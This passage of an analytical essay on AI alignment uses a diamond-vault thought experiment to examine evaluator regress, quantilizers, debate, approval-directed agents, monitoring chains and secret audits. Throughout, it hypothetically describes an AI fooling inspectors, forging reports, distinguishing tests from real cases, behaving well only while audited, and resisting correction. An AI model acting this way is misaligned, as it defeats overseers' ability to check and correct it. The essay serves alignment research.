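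Lewis only needs the right constraint to exist, while a designer has to bring it about. She can choose the network, the penalties and the order of training, but she needs a reason to think her choices favour the diamond. Suppose she tries a thousand training methods and keeps the one whose system does best in the inspector's audits. A method that produced systems aimed at pleasing the inspector would do at least as well. Her choice of bias would then depend on his verdicts, as the labels did, so Putnam's objection would apply to it too.

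She could avoid this by choosing the bias on theoretical grounds, or by testing it on problems where she already knows the truth. She would then need a reason to think the theory or the test results also apply to the vault. Like the person arguing with Lewis's sceptic, she might be right without being able to prove it, but she still has to decide whether to put the system in charge of the diamond.

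## Changing what the feedback is about

So far, people have judged what happened in the vault, and each new inspector has judged it more carefully. A designer who can't be sure that her training method favours protecting the diamond could instead ask people to judge events that never happened, the system's reasoning, or its plans.

### Labels for imagined worlds

To teach a system about bridges, *Stable Pointers to Value II* first considers training a classifier on the system's camera footage, then on its model of the world. Even the second method leaves open the hypothesis that success means "whatever people labelled a success", which no label can contradict. Demski's third option is for people to judge the system's hypotheses about what they want, while the system tries to anticipate those judgements when choosing between them.

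He isn't sure exactly how this should work. One version asks people to classify made-up examples, including some from worlds where nobody is evaluating anything. The vault's owners might use these:

| Imagined case | Owners' verdict | A diamond is in the vault | Somebody records a success | An inspector who looked would record a success | People who read a full description would call it a success |
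|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is in a vault on a planet where nobody has ever lived | success | yes | no | yes | yes |
| An inspector takes a glass copy for the diamond and records a success | failure | no | yes | yes | no |
| The glass copy is in the vault on the empty planet | failure | no | no | yes | no |

The second row is the case that the owners couldn't get from audits, because when a copy fools a real inspector, his mistake becomes the label. The owners can label an imagined mistake correctly because they decided what is in the vault when they made up the case.

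The empty planet alone would not have been enough. A commenter on Demski's essay worries about a system that creates things that would hack the brains of anyone alive to see them. Such a system needs a model of what evaluators would do, but the evaluators don't have to exist. The two glass copies count against such a system, because they would fool an inspector who saw them, but the owners still call them failures.

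The goal in the last column survives, and it is much safer than the inspector goal because people who know about the copy won't approve of it. That safety depends on the description being complete, since a description that left out the glass would get the copy approved. If the owners write the descriptions, the system has to connect their words with its own model of the world, and an ontology mismatch could make it connect them to the wrong things. If the cases come from the system's model, somebody has to explain them to the owners, a problem that Demski calls "its own pandora's box".

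The verdicts are also labels, so the hypothesis "cases that people labelled a success, real or imagined" fits every row. No label could contradict it, just as none could contradict the earlier version. To rule it out, people would have to reject the hypothesis directly, however well it fits.

### Learning with no trusted feedback

In *Learning Normativity* (2020), Demski asks what a system would need in order to learn from such judgements when none of them is completely reliable. His main example is grammar. People make mistakes when they speak, so correct usage isn't simply whatever they say. They can usually recognise a correct sentence, but not always, and linguists can't state all the rules. Children learn the language anyway, and some people end up using it better than their teachers.

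Children learn correct usage even though nobody has a final measurement of it, which looks like a counterexample to the regress argument. But they may succeed because they have a helpful inductive bias. Demski says that learning without a fully trusted standard is no problem for a Bayesian who starts with the right prior, which plays the same role as that bias. The difficulty is getting the right prior into a machine.

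Demski wants a system that can doubt any piece of feedback. For example, people could say only how strongly a label counts in favour of an answer, so that later evidence could still outweigh a label that multiplies the odds by nine. He also wants the system to be able to reinterpret feedback, perhaps because it finds that a supervisor makes worse judgements just before lunch. But then the system has to learn how to interpret feedback, and somebody has to define what it means to interpret it well.

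This is the same regress, with learning methods in place of inspectors. If designers can't specify a goal, they can have the system learn it, and if they can't specify how to learn it, they can have the system learn that too, and so on. Each step seems to gain something but leaves something new to specify. Demski proposes a single learner that learns at all these levels at once and applies what it learns at one level to the others. For example, a preference for simple explanations is a good starting point at nearly every level.

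People would also give feedback on how the system reaches its answers. In a comment, Demski explains why this could rule out a hypothesis that fits the data better than the right one. The most accurate model of the rewards is that they come from the reward button, but people could tell the system not to think of reward that way. Such a veto would not have to outweigh the advantage that the label goal gains from predictable labelling errors.

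But an ordinary Bayesian learner doesn't generalise from a veto. Suppose it gives the outcome goal a probability of 40%, and goals about the inspector and the written record 30% each. If people veto the inspector goal, the learner rescales the other two to add up to 100%, and the record goal rises to about 43%. People would presumably want it to fall, because it is wrong in the same way as the inspector goal. If there were many such goals, people would have to find and veto each one.

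So the system needs to learn what kinds of hypothesis people reject. A separate part that learned this and supervised the rest could have bad goals of its own. Demski therefore wants people to be able to give feedback on the whole process, including the parts that handle feedback. He admits that this would require much better tools for seeing how a system works, and that a system that started out badly enough could misinterpret whatever people told it.

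### Recursive quantilizers

Demski's attempt to build such a learner uses quantilizers, which optimise only mildly because their scores may be wrong. A quantilizer starts with a safe distribution, a way of picking options at random that seldom leads to catastrophe. It scores the options with a value function and picks at random from the top fraction q. If a fraction c of the safe distribution is catastrophic, the chance of picking a catastrophe is at most c/q, which it reaches when all the catastrophic options are in the top fraction.

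For example, if c is one in 10,000 and q is 1%, the risk is at most 1%, even if the value function is badly wrong. An ordinary optimiser always picks the option with the highest score, so it is certain to cause a catastrophe if a mistake gives a catastrophic option the highest score.

Demski's *Recursive Quantilizers II* (2020) applies this to the choice of an entire question-answering system. Such a system can answer questions about the vault, but it can also say how to score other question-answering systems and which ones are safe to choose from. The procedure is:

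1. People provide a safe distribution over question-answering systems and a value function. The value function scores each system using all the feedback people have given, including examples of good and bad reasoning.
2. A quantilizer uses these to select systems.
3. A faster model learns to imitate its selections.
4. That model produces two systems independently. One provides a new value function and the other a new safe distribution.
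5. A quantilizer uses these to select systems again. Steps 3 to 5 repeat until another round would change nothing.

An earlier version, in *Learning Normativity*, judged the starting systems only by what they led to. Malign starting systems could choose harmless-looking successors with subtle bugs and then disappear. People couldn't train against these malign systems by giving feedback on the final ones, because the malign systems were already gone.

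In the revised version, people's feedback always applies literally in the first round, so a system that ignores it scores badly. Later rounds can interpret the same feedback less literally. If the owners had called a glass copy a success by mistake, a later system might infer that they hadn't meant it. Demski hopes this will let the system reinterpret what people say without being able to ignore it. He thinks a practical version would put this safeguard at risk, because people would keep adding feedback during training, and a half-trained system might already be sure that they were mistaken.

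The procedure ends the series of levels when another round would change nothing, at which point the systems are choosing systems like themselves. But this guarantees only that they agree with one another. Systems that judged everything by the inspector's record could presumably also keep choosing systems like themselves. The result depends on the starting point, so the procedure has to start in the right basin of attraction, a set of starting points from which each round makes things better.

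Demski doubts that quantilizers can ensure this. Each round adds some risk, and if the limit is 1% per round, the limit on the total reaches 100% after 100 rounds. He suggests that the systems might get better at recognising catastrophes over time. If the risk started at 1% and halved each round, the total would stay below 2% however many rounds there were, but he has no argument that the risk would fall fast enough.

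He also suspects that many wrong sets of values are as consistent as the right one. Suppose that one in 1,000 systems in the safe distribution is good enough, while one in 100 leads to consistent but disastrous values. To pick out the good ones, q has to be about one in 1,000. The limit c/q is then 10, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1.

In a comment, Demski suggests starting with a system that is already good and considering only small changes to it. But a small change to the system's value function could make it prefer successors with the opposite values. By the time he wrote the essay, he was beginning to think that quantilizers were the wrong place to start.

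### Whether a method has to work forever

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who reviewed the idea for the Alignment Newsletter, asked Demski in the comments on *Recursive Quantilizers II* why a system should handle feedback at levels where people never give any. If people couldn't give feedback at level 6 or above, would Demski be happy with a version that stopped at level 5? Demski replied that lessons from the lower levels should carry over. He said that if people couldn't give feedback at level 6 because it was too much to keep in mind, the system should reason as if it had the feedback they would have given with more working memory.

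They disagreed more fundamentally about how long a method has to keep working. Shah preferred to notice when a method stops working, fix it and carry on. He rejected the idea that alignment needs a method that works at every level of capability. He agreed that any fixed way of interpreting feedback would fail for a sufficiently powerful system. But he expected a fixed interpretation to be fine for a system that was merely much better than humans, which people could then use to help design the next one.

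Shah gave the example of an AI that follows a simple, safe policy except in situations on an approved list, which people extend over time. If the list is too short, the owners can see that the AI is failing to do its job. If this works, it is a good answer to the regress argument. Every set of inspectors may have some gap, but the gap does little harm if the owners replace the inspectors before the AI can exploit it. Shah added that the owners must still be able to fix the problem when they find it, which they could not do if the AI behaved well only until it was strong enough to resist them.

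Demski thought even a small excess over human ability could be dangerous. A system slightly smarter than anyone who has ever lived, with slightly wrong values, could subtly steer alignment research in the wrong direction. Society also rewards small advantages disproportionately, so an author slightly better than every human author could gain enormous influence. He expected designers to tire of revising their methods by hand and want to automate the revision, which would bring them back to learning at all levels.

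Shah's approach depends on knowing roughly how capable the system is. Demski pointed out that GPT-3 could imitate many people, so it probably knew more than any single imitation revealed. Shah thought that good methods might keep working as computing power, model size and data grew by many orders of magnitude. That could be true, but neither had measurements to settle it, and the owners might already be relying on the method by the time anyone did.

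*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) proposes a way to build goals that let people make such revisions. The agent predicts how much reward it would get if it could prevent an update without penalty, and it receives that amount for accepting the update, so it should have no reason to resist. In two experiments in simple grid worlds, agents learned such goals and behaved as intended. An agent like this could still have a label goal, but its owners could replace the goal once they noticed.

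### Feedback as an attempt to communicate

People who label a case are usually trying to tell the system something. In *Communication Prior as Alignment Strategy* (2020), John Wentworth proposes that an AI should use this fact. In his example, Alice has a red triangle, a blue square or a red circle, and can send Bob one of three messages to tell him which.

| Alice's message | What it means literally | What Bob should conclude |
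|---|---|---|
| "My object is round" | the circle | the circle |
| "My object is red" | the triangle or the circle | the triangle |
| "This is not a pipe" | any of the three | the square |

If Alice had the circle, "round" would have identified it, so "red" must mean the triangle. In symbols, let X be the object and m the message. Bob starts with P₀(X|m), the probability of X if m is literally true. He then repeatedly calculates

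Pₖ₊₁(X|m) = P(X | m is true, and Alice chose m to maximise Pₖ(X|m)).

In this example, one step produces the last column, and further steps change nothing. Many other codes would work equally well if Alice and Bob both knew them, and starting from the literal meaning selects one.

The same reasoning could help with the vault. All the audited cases fit the goal "make the inspector record a diamond", so the labels can't show whether the owners cared about the diamond or only the inspector's record, but their reasons for collecting the labels might. Owners who wanted only a record would have had little reason to audit the camera, so their decision to hire an inspector suggests that they wanted to know about something that neither he nor the camera could guarantee.

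This helps only if the AI already wants to do what the owners mean. An AI that wanted the record could infer what they mean and ignore it. Wentworth admits that his idea "solves basically none of the core problems of alignment" because designers still need a good enough model of people and a way to point the AI at their values. He hopes to gain tolerance for errors. The AI could even treat its own source code as a message from its programmers and correct small mistakes in it.

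It also needs to know how carefully people choose their messages. If Alice doesn't think ahead and says "red" when she has the circle, Bob will be certain that she has the triangle. If he had taken her literally, he would have given the circle and the triangle a probability of one half each. Shah mentions research that similarly found the literal assumption more robust, presumably because it doesn't rule out things people sometimes mean.

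In the comments on *Learning Normativity*, Demski objects that an AI built this way might never get beyond the model of communication its designers gave it. Wentworth largely agrees. He says the strategy relies on the AI improving on that model and that essentially no theory supports this.

An AI that is unsure what people meant could also ask them. Yudkowsky suggests asking whether they meant "strawberry" or "things that make humans think they're strawberries". The AI would have to ask in words, or describe a hypothetical case in detail from several points of view. It couldn't find out by experiment, for the same reason it couldn't test the button hypothesis by pressing the button. If it asked User2 in advance, she could say that plastic strawberries don't count, even though she would press the button for one that fooled her.

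The AI might also learn to control the channel that carries her answer, so it has to ask before it has any incentive to do so. Yudkowsky suggests that in the meantime it could act conservatively, staying as close as possible to the examples people had approved. If every strawberry in training came from the supermarket, it would buy the same brand from the same shop.

### Approval of plans instead of results

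Paul Christiano's approval-directed agents still target the evaluator's approval, but they seek it before acting. Byrnes (2026) builds on Demski's discussion to explain the difference in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*. An agent that wants people to approve of the result will deceive them if that works, whereas an approval-directed agent considers what they think of the plan now. The vault's inspector might be delighted tomorrow with a glass copy that he mistakes for the diamond, but if he hears the plan today, he will reject it.

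The AI then gains nothing by tampering with tomorrow's record, so this usefully changes which label it aims at without requiring the label goal to disappear. But no person can judge every plan. Byrnes estimates that an AI would need billions or trillions of such judgements, while a single human considers several plans a second. The AI would have to use a learned imitation of its supervisor, which could differ from her, so designers would need to know how well the imitation matched what she would say.

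The supervisor also has to understand the plans. If an AI designing nanotechnology had an idea based on concepts no human had heard of, an accurate imitation of the supervisor wouldn't be able to judge it. The same would be true of a plan to guard the diamond using some unfamiliar property of transistors. Designers could have the AI reject every plan the supervisor didn't understand, but it might then be much less capable than an AI that planned freely.

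Christiano hoped to solve both problems with iterated distillation and amplification, in which people use AI assistants to make better judgements and then train new assistants to imitate the result. Byrnes has never believed this would work well, and expects the resulting systems to be too weak to matter much. He still thinks the idea of approval-directed agents may be worth saving, because people sometimes work in a similar way.

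Byrnes imagines a man called Alex who greatly admires Hugh and knows that Hugh values honesty. Alex would love Hugh to think he is honest, and may be sure he could trick Hugh into thinking so. But when Alex considers the trick, he imagines what Hugh would think of it, and the thought puts him off. Byrnes suggests this happens because the brain has an innate reward for imagined approval. Alex might still go through with the trick if he had other strong reasons.

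This is some evidence against the bolder version of premise 4. Alex learned to value honesty through other people's approval, a measurement he could fool, yet he came to care about being honest and not just about seeming honest. Byrnes believes that some people act on this kind of pride even when they are confident that nobody will find out, or that the people they care about most will despise them for it. This shows that a brain can work this way, but not how often that happens or whether an AI trained on approval would work the same way.

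An imagined supervisor can also be wrong. Byrnes notes that the imagined approval depends on what Alex believes Hugh values, whatever Hugh really thinks, and that Alex could even imagine a cartoon character instead. A commenter asks what would correct the imagined approval if it came to differ from what is good. Real approval could correct some errors, but an AI that learned to fool its real supervisor could also train its imagined one to approve of the deception.

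Byrnes replies that he has no plan for aligning such an AI and studies these cases to learn how brains produce them. He says he doesn't know whether the analogy solves either of the two problems or leads to safe AI.

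## Who checks the last checker, and when it matters

Designers who ask people to judge plans or imagined cases still train the learner on somebody's verdict, and however many checks they add, nobody checks the last one. An endless series can be harmless, as with the natural numbers. Whether this one is harmless depends on what the designers need the checks to do.

In an example cited by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Graham Priest imagines an endless row of objects. Each is active only if the one before it makes it active, so they are either all active or all passive. If they are all active, the state of each object explains the state of the next, but nothing in the row explains why they aren't all passive. Ricki Bliss makes a similar point about a regress of things that depend on one another for their existence. The regress is harmless if the question is why each thing exists,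 but vicious if the question is why anything exists at all.

Suppose each of the vault's inspectors tells the truth only because the next one would catch him lying. They could all be honest or all be lying, and hiring more of them wouldn't show which. Bob Hale calls an explanation transmissive if one thing has a property because the next thing has it, as with these inspectors' honesty. But an inspector who is right because he has sharp eyes and a magnifying glass would be right even if nobody checked him, so the explanation of his accuracy isn't transmissive.

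If the owners want the inspectors to make the AI aim at the diamond, the regress is vicious by Bliss's test, because only something outside the series of checks, such as inductive bias, could explain why the AI aims at it. If the owners only want to keep the diamond, they have the easier task of working out whether the AI could ever do better by tampering with the last check than by guarding the diamond.

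### The gap that each check leaves

The gap at level n is the set of cases the AI can bring about in which the nth measurement differs from the outcome. It includes cases where the AI fools the inspector or forges his report. If the gap is empty, the owners lose nothing even if the AI's only goal is a good report.

The gap depends on the AI's abilities as well as on the check. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the AI has 64 tricks that get past the first inspector, and each further check stops half of the remaining tricks.

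| What the AI learns before each new check | First inspector | 1 more check | 2 more | 3 more | 6 more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 64 | 32 | 16 | 8 | 1 |
| 8 new tricks | 64 | 36 | 22 | 15 | 9 |
| Enough to triple its working tricks | 64 | 96 | 144 | 216 | 729 |

In the first row, one more check could stop the last trick and end the problem. In the second, the number of working tricks settles at about 8, because each check then stops as many tricks as the AI has just learned. In the third, the number grows by half each time, even though every check is as good as those in the first row. If the AI's progress multiplies its working tricks by a and each check stops a fraction c of them, the number shrinks only if c is greater than 1 − 1/a. For example, if the AI triples its tricks, each check must stop more than two-thirds of them.

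Counting tricks is a crude way to measure the danger, because an AI that searches well needs only one. Shrinking the gap from 64 tricks to 9 makes the owners safer if the remaining tricks are hard to find, or if they are harder for the AI to carry out than guarding the diamond. The owners also can't count tricks they haven't thought of. If their latest inspection finds nothing wrong, the gap may be empty, or it may contain only tricks the inspection can't detect.

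### Guards who watch other guards

Economists have studied the same regress among people. Hurwicz's Nobel Prize lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007), takes its question from the Roman poet Juvenal, who thought guarding a wife was useless because nobody could trust the guards. Hurwicz observes that guarding the guards seems to require an infinite number of them, and that "an infinity of guardians is not usually available". Yet many societies enforce their rules fairly well, and he suggests several ways the regress can end.

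Some rules need no guard. Hurwicz mentions car parks with devices that slash the tyres of anyone who leaves by the wrong exit. A thick vault wall also works without a guard, by putting some tricks out of the AI's reach.

Other rules depend on people who suffer when the guards fail. If the police are corrupt and so are their elected supervisors, voters can throw the supervisors out. Nobody needs to supervise the voters, because they want protection from crime for its own sake. But they have to notice that something is wrong, and if they were fooled by the appearance of good policing, they would re-elect the supervisors.

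Hurwicz also describes three guards in a circle. The first watches the treasure and the third guard, the second watches the first, and the third watches the second. This works if watching a guard is enough to keep him honest. But it has the same weakness as Priest's row, because three corrupt guards would have no reason to stop.

In *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, Strulovici (2021) objects that guards in a circle could collude, since each has some indirect control over whoever is watching him. He instead studies an endless line of monitors, each of whom can pay to investigate the one before him and earns a reward for exposing a false accusation. The monitors have no ethical motives, and neighbours can make secret deals.

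The reward for exposing a monitor has to be at least as large as the fine the monitor would pay, or the monitor could bribe the investigator to stay silent. But a large reward tempts the investigator to invent accusations without investigating. The fine for a false accusation has to be larger than the reward to deter this, because the next monitor might fail to uncover the lie. The next monitor's reward then has to match that larger fine, so rewards and fines keep rising with each monitor added. Strulovici proves that if investigations can fail and there is any upper limit on rewards, no monitor will investigate truthfully.

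The rewards may grow slowly. Suppose an investigation costs $1 and uncovers a lie 80% of the time, and no reward can exceed $100. The proof then guarantees growth of only about 0.2% per monitor, so the rewards might take about 2,300 monitors to reach the limit. But once one monitor has no reason to investigate, the one before him can lie safely, and the failure spreads back to the start of the line. A short line fails too, because nobody watches the last monitor.

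Strulovici concludes that institutions need some people who behave ethically. Hurwicz agrees that such people help, and calls them "intervenors" if they also have the power to discourage corruption in others. He thinks intervenors exist but are rare. An intervenor has something like an outcome goal, whereas a guard who is honest only because he fears dismissal may steal once nobody can catch him. The owners could end the regress by appointing an intervenor. But to use an AI as the intervenor, they would first have to give it the right goal, which was the original problem.

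### Testing the inspector in secret

*But Who will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman 2010, a working paper; final version 2012) describes a way to motivate a monitor without relying on the monitor's ethics. In Rahman's example, a restaurant owner, Ann, hires Bob to count the till every night and report any mismatch with the bills. If she pays a bonus for finding a mismatch, Bob can report one without counting. If she pays him the same whatever he reports, he has no reason to count. So Ann sometimes secretly takes money from the till, and she pays Bob only if his report matches what she did.

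The vault's owners could similarly hide the diamond before one in five inspections. Suppose an inspection costs the inspector $1 in time and trouble, and the owners pay him $2.50 for correctly reporting that the diamond is there, $10 for correctly reporting that it is missing, and nothing for a wrong report.

| What the inspector does | Average pay | Average gain after his trouble |
|---|---|---|
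| Looks and reports what he sees | 0.8 × $2.50 + 0.2 × $10 = $4 | $3 |
| Stays at home and reports a diamond | 0.8 × $2.50 = $2 | $2 |
| Stays at home and reports it missing | 0.2 × $10 = $2 | $2 |

The inspector does best by looking. (Rahman's formula gives payments half as large, which leave him exactly indifferent between looking and guessing.) The owners don't need a second inspector to check the first, because they already know the answer to the question they ask him.

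In the formal model, an owner secretly tells a worker, Friday, to shirk now and then. She pays the monitor, Robinson, only if his report matches her instruction to Friday. The scheme works only if Robinson doesn't find out the instruction and the owner keeps her promise to pay. Rahman admits that collusion would defeat it, since Friday could tell Robinson what to report. He gives many real examples of such tests, including pictures of bombs that American airport authorities superimpose on inspectors' X-ray screens. An AI inspector that could tell the owners' tests from real thefts would have to be accurate only in the tests to be rewarded.

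Rahman then asks whether the owner must worry about Robinson's own lapses. If a lapse would change the reports in some situation, she can discourage it with payments like the ones above. If it would never change them, she can allow it, because she can still use the reports to detect when Friday shirks. The same reasoning applies if Robinson then has a further undetectable lapse. If everybody has only finitely many options, this series of lapses must end at something Robinson is willing to do.

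Rahman's result still requires that Friday's lapses be detectable. In one of Rahman's examples, Friday can also play solitaire, which looks exactly like work to Robinson and is at least as pleasant for Friday, so no payments can get him to work. A glass copy that no inspector can tell from a diamond would cause the same problem in the vault. The result therefore ends the series of monitors only where some available check would reveal what the worker did, which is close to assuming that the gap is already empty.

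These payments change what Bob does without changing what he cares about. If Ann stopped testing him, he would stop counting. Secret tests might have more effect on an AI, because training on them could change its goal. But the owners would label every test using what they knew they had done with the diamond, so the goal "match the owners' records" would fit every label.

### Random and delayed audits

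The owners can save money by auditing only some cases, chosen at random. Rahman relates his results to Gary Becker's 1968 model of crime, in which large penalties can make up for rare enforcement. Suppose an AI gains 1 from an unnoticed trick and loses F if an audit exposes it. The owners audit a fraction p of cases, and an audit exposes the trick with probability d. Cheating doesn't pay if

pdF > 1 − pd.

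If the owners audit 1% of cases and always spot the trick, the penalty has to exceed 99. If they spot it half the time, it has to exceed 199. If they can never spot it, no penalty is large enough. Random audits let the owners run a good check on fewer cases, but they don't make the check's gap smaller. Random audits also fail if the AI can predict which cases the owners will audit, because it can then behave well in those and cheat in the rest.

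Delaying the audit can sometimes shrink the gap. An AI that hides a theft today may have to fool instruments that don't exist yet and that it may not be able to predict. Some fakes also come to light without an audit, for example when the owners try to sell the stone. But the owners would have to wait years for their labels, and the AI could use those years to take control of the audit. Discovering a theft five years late can help the owners train the next system, but it may be too late to recover the diamond.

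Both kinds of audit deter an AI only while it expects someone to check. An AI that aimed at a good record would have no reason to keep guarding the diamond if it learned that the audits had ended.

### Settling an argument by checking one step

AI debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, could let a person judge an argument that is too long for her to check. Suppose one of two debating AIs claims that a 1,000-step plan will leave the diamond in the vault, and the person has time to check only one step. The AI divides the plan into ten stretches of 100 steps and states what the situation will be at the end of each. If its claim is false, at least one stretch can't lead from its stated beginning to its stated end, and the opponent picks that stretch. The first AI divides that stretch into ten, and the opponent picks again. After a third round, only one step is left, which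 the person can check herself.

This works if the opponent can find the mistake. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes the obfuscated-arguments problem, in which a debater splits a false claim so that only one part is wrong and neither side can work out which part in a reasonable time. The paper's example is testing whether a number is prime. Suppose a debater claims that a huge number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. The debater divides the possible values of the smaller factor into a thousand ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. The opponent can quickly establish that the number isn't prime, but to pick out the false claim it would have to find the factor, which nobody knows how to do quickly for numbers of that size.

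In prover-estimator debate, the opponent gives a probability for each part instead of finding the mistake. In this example, the opponent could give every range a 0.1% chance of containing the smaller factor. The first debater then has to challenge one of these estimates, but it can't tell which, because it doesn't know where the factor is either. If the first debater hides the mistake again in the next round, the opponent's probability is wrong by at most 1/q² for q parts, which is one in a million for a thousand parts.

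The guarantee covers problems that split into parts in a stable enough way, which roughly means small errors about the parts don't overturn the answer. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) presents another protocol, with worst-case guarantees for a stronger kind of equilibrium, in which a debater's strategy is best whatever its opponent does.

The chain of checks in a debate ends with a person, who judges the last step herself. She can still be wrong. If the last step is "the stone on the pedestal is the diamond", splitting the argument into steps hasn't made the glass copy any easier to recognise. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that safety arguments based on debate need a trusted reward signal and assumptions about convergence, exploration and obfuscated arguments.

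Even if all of this holds, the theorems are about which strategies win. A debater that only wanted to win would be honest while it faced a capable opponent and a competent judge, but it might behave differently afterward. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) adds that honest debaters may still disclose information they shouldn't while arguing.

### What disagreement can prove

Owners who use several AI judges may have no correct answers to check them against. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety*, calls the resulting regress "infinite monitoring chains". He points out that if two judges disagree about whether an answer is right, at least one is wrong, but if they agree, both could be right or both wrong.

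Suppose two judges each mark ten answers as right or wrong, and they disagree about six. Each time they disagree, one of them is wrong, so together they have made at least six mistakes, and at least one judge has made three or more. If the owners require 80% accuracy, they know that at least one judge has failed, though they can't tell which. Unlike the method for estimating accuracy from three sensors, this doesn't require the judges' errors to be independent. But if the judges had agreed about all ten answers, they could both have marked any number of them correctly, from zero to ten.

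Corrada-Emmanuel turns this into an alarm. A program goes through every possible count of correct answers and checks whether all the judges could have met the owners' standard. If no count allows this, the alarm goes off, and in principle it never goes off by mistake.

His main example doesn't seem to work, however. Two graders compared 25 pairs of chatbot replies and chose the first reply, the second or a tie. He reports that for one of the three correct verdicts, at least one grader must have been wrong at least half the time. But suppose the first reply was really better in 4 pairs, the second was better in 16, and 5 were ties. Both graders could then have been right at least 60% of the time for each correct verdict and still produced his counts. The reasoning about disagreement is still valid.

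He also suggests that judging gets simpler further along the chain, because a model may write a long reply while its judge only has to choose one of three verdicts. But a short verdict can be hard to get right. A good glass copy can fool the vault's inspector even though he has only two verdicts to choose from.

In a companion paper, *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025), Corrada-Emmanuel proposes treating a supposed answer key as one more judge. If the key disagrees with the other judges, the error may be in the key. The method gives no warning when all the judges make the same mistake. It also reveals nothing about the judges' goals, and if developers trained AI judges to avoid triggering the alarm, the judges might simply learn to agree with each other.

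### An ideally informed evaluator

Many of these difficulties would disappear if the owners found an evaluator who knew everything relevant about each case, including whatever the AI knew, and who always reported what she believed. She would spot every trick in the cases she audited, and she could settle a debate without hearing the arguments. Other judges would be right exactly when they agreed with her. She would have to be honest as well as knowledgeable, because a monitor in Strulovici's line who discovers the truth can still take a bribe to hide it.

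For some outcomes, her considered verdict might be the standard. Perhaps a good essay is just one that a fully informed reader would think good, so her verdict couldn't differ from the outcome. She would also never be wrong about whether the diamond is in the vault, though that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

She would still close only part of the gap, because the AI might keep her out of the vault or change her report. An AI that aimed at what she would conclude if she looked would guard the diamond even if nobody asked her, since her conclusion would always match the facts. In practice, the owners could treat this goal as an outcome goal. An AI that aimed at whatever got recorded would guard the diamond only until it found an easier way to get the right entry recorded.

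If every report in training reached the record unchanged, both goals would fit all her labels. To tell the goals apart, the owners would need cases where someone altered her report but they still knew what she originally wrote. They could stage some of these themselves, much as Ann takes money from her own till, but they would be relying on the AI to treat other people's forgeries, and its own, the same way it treats the staged ones.
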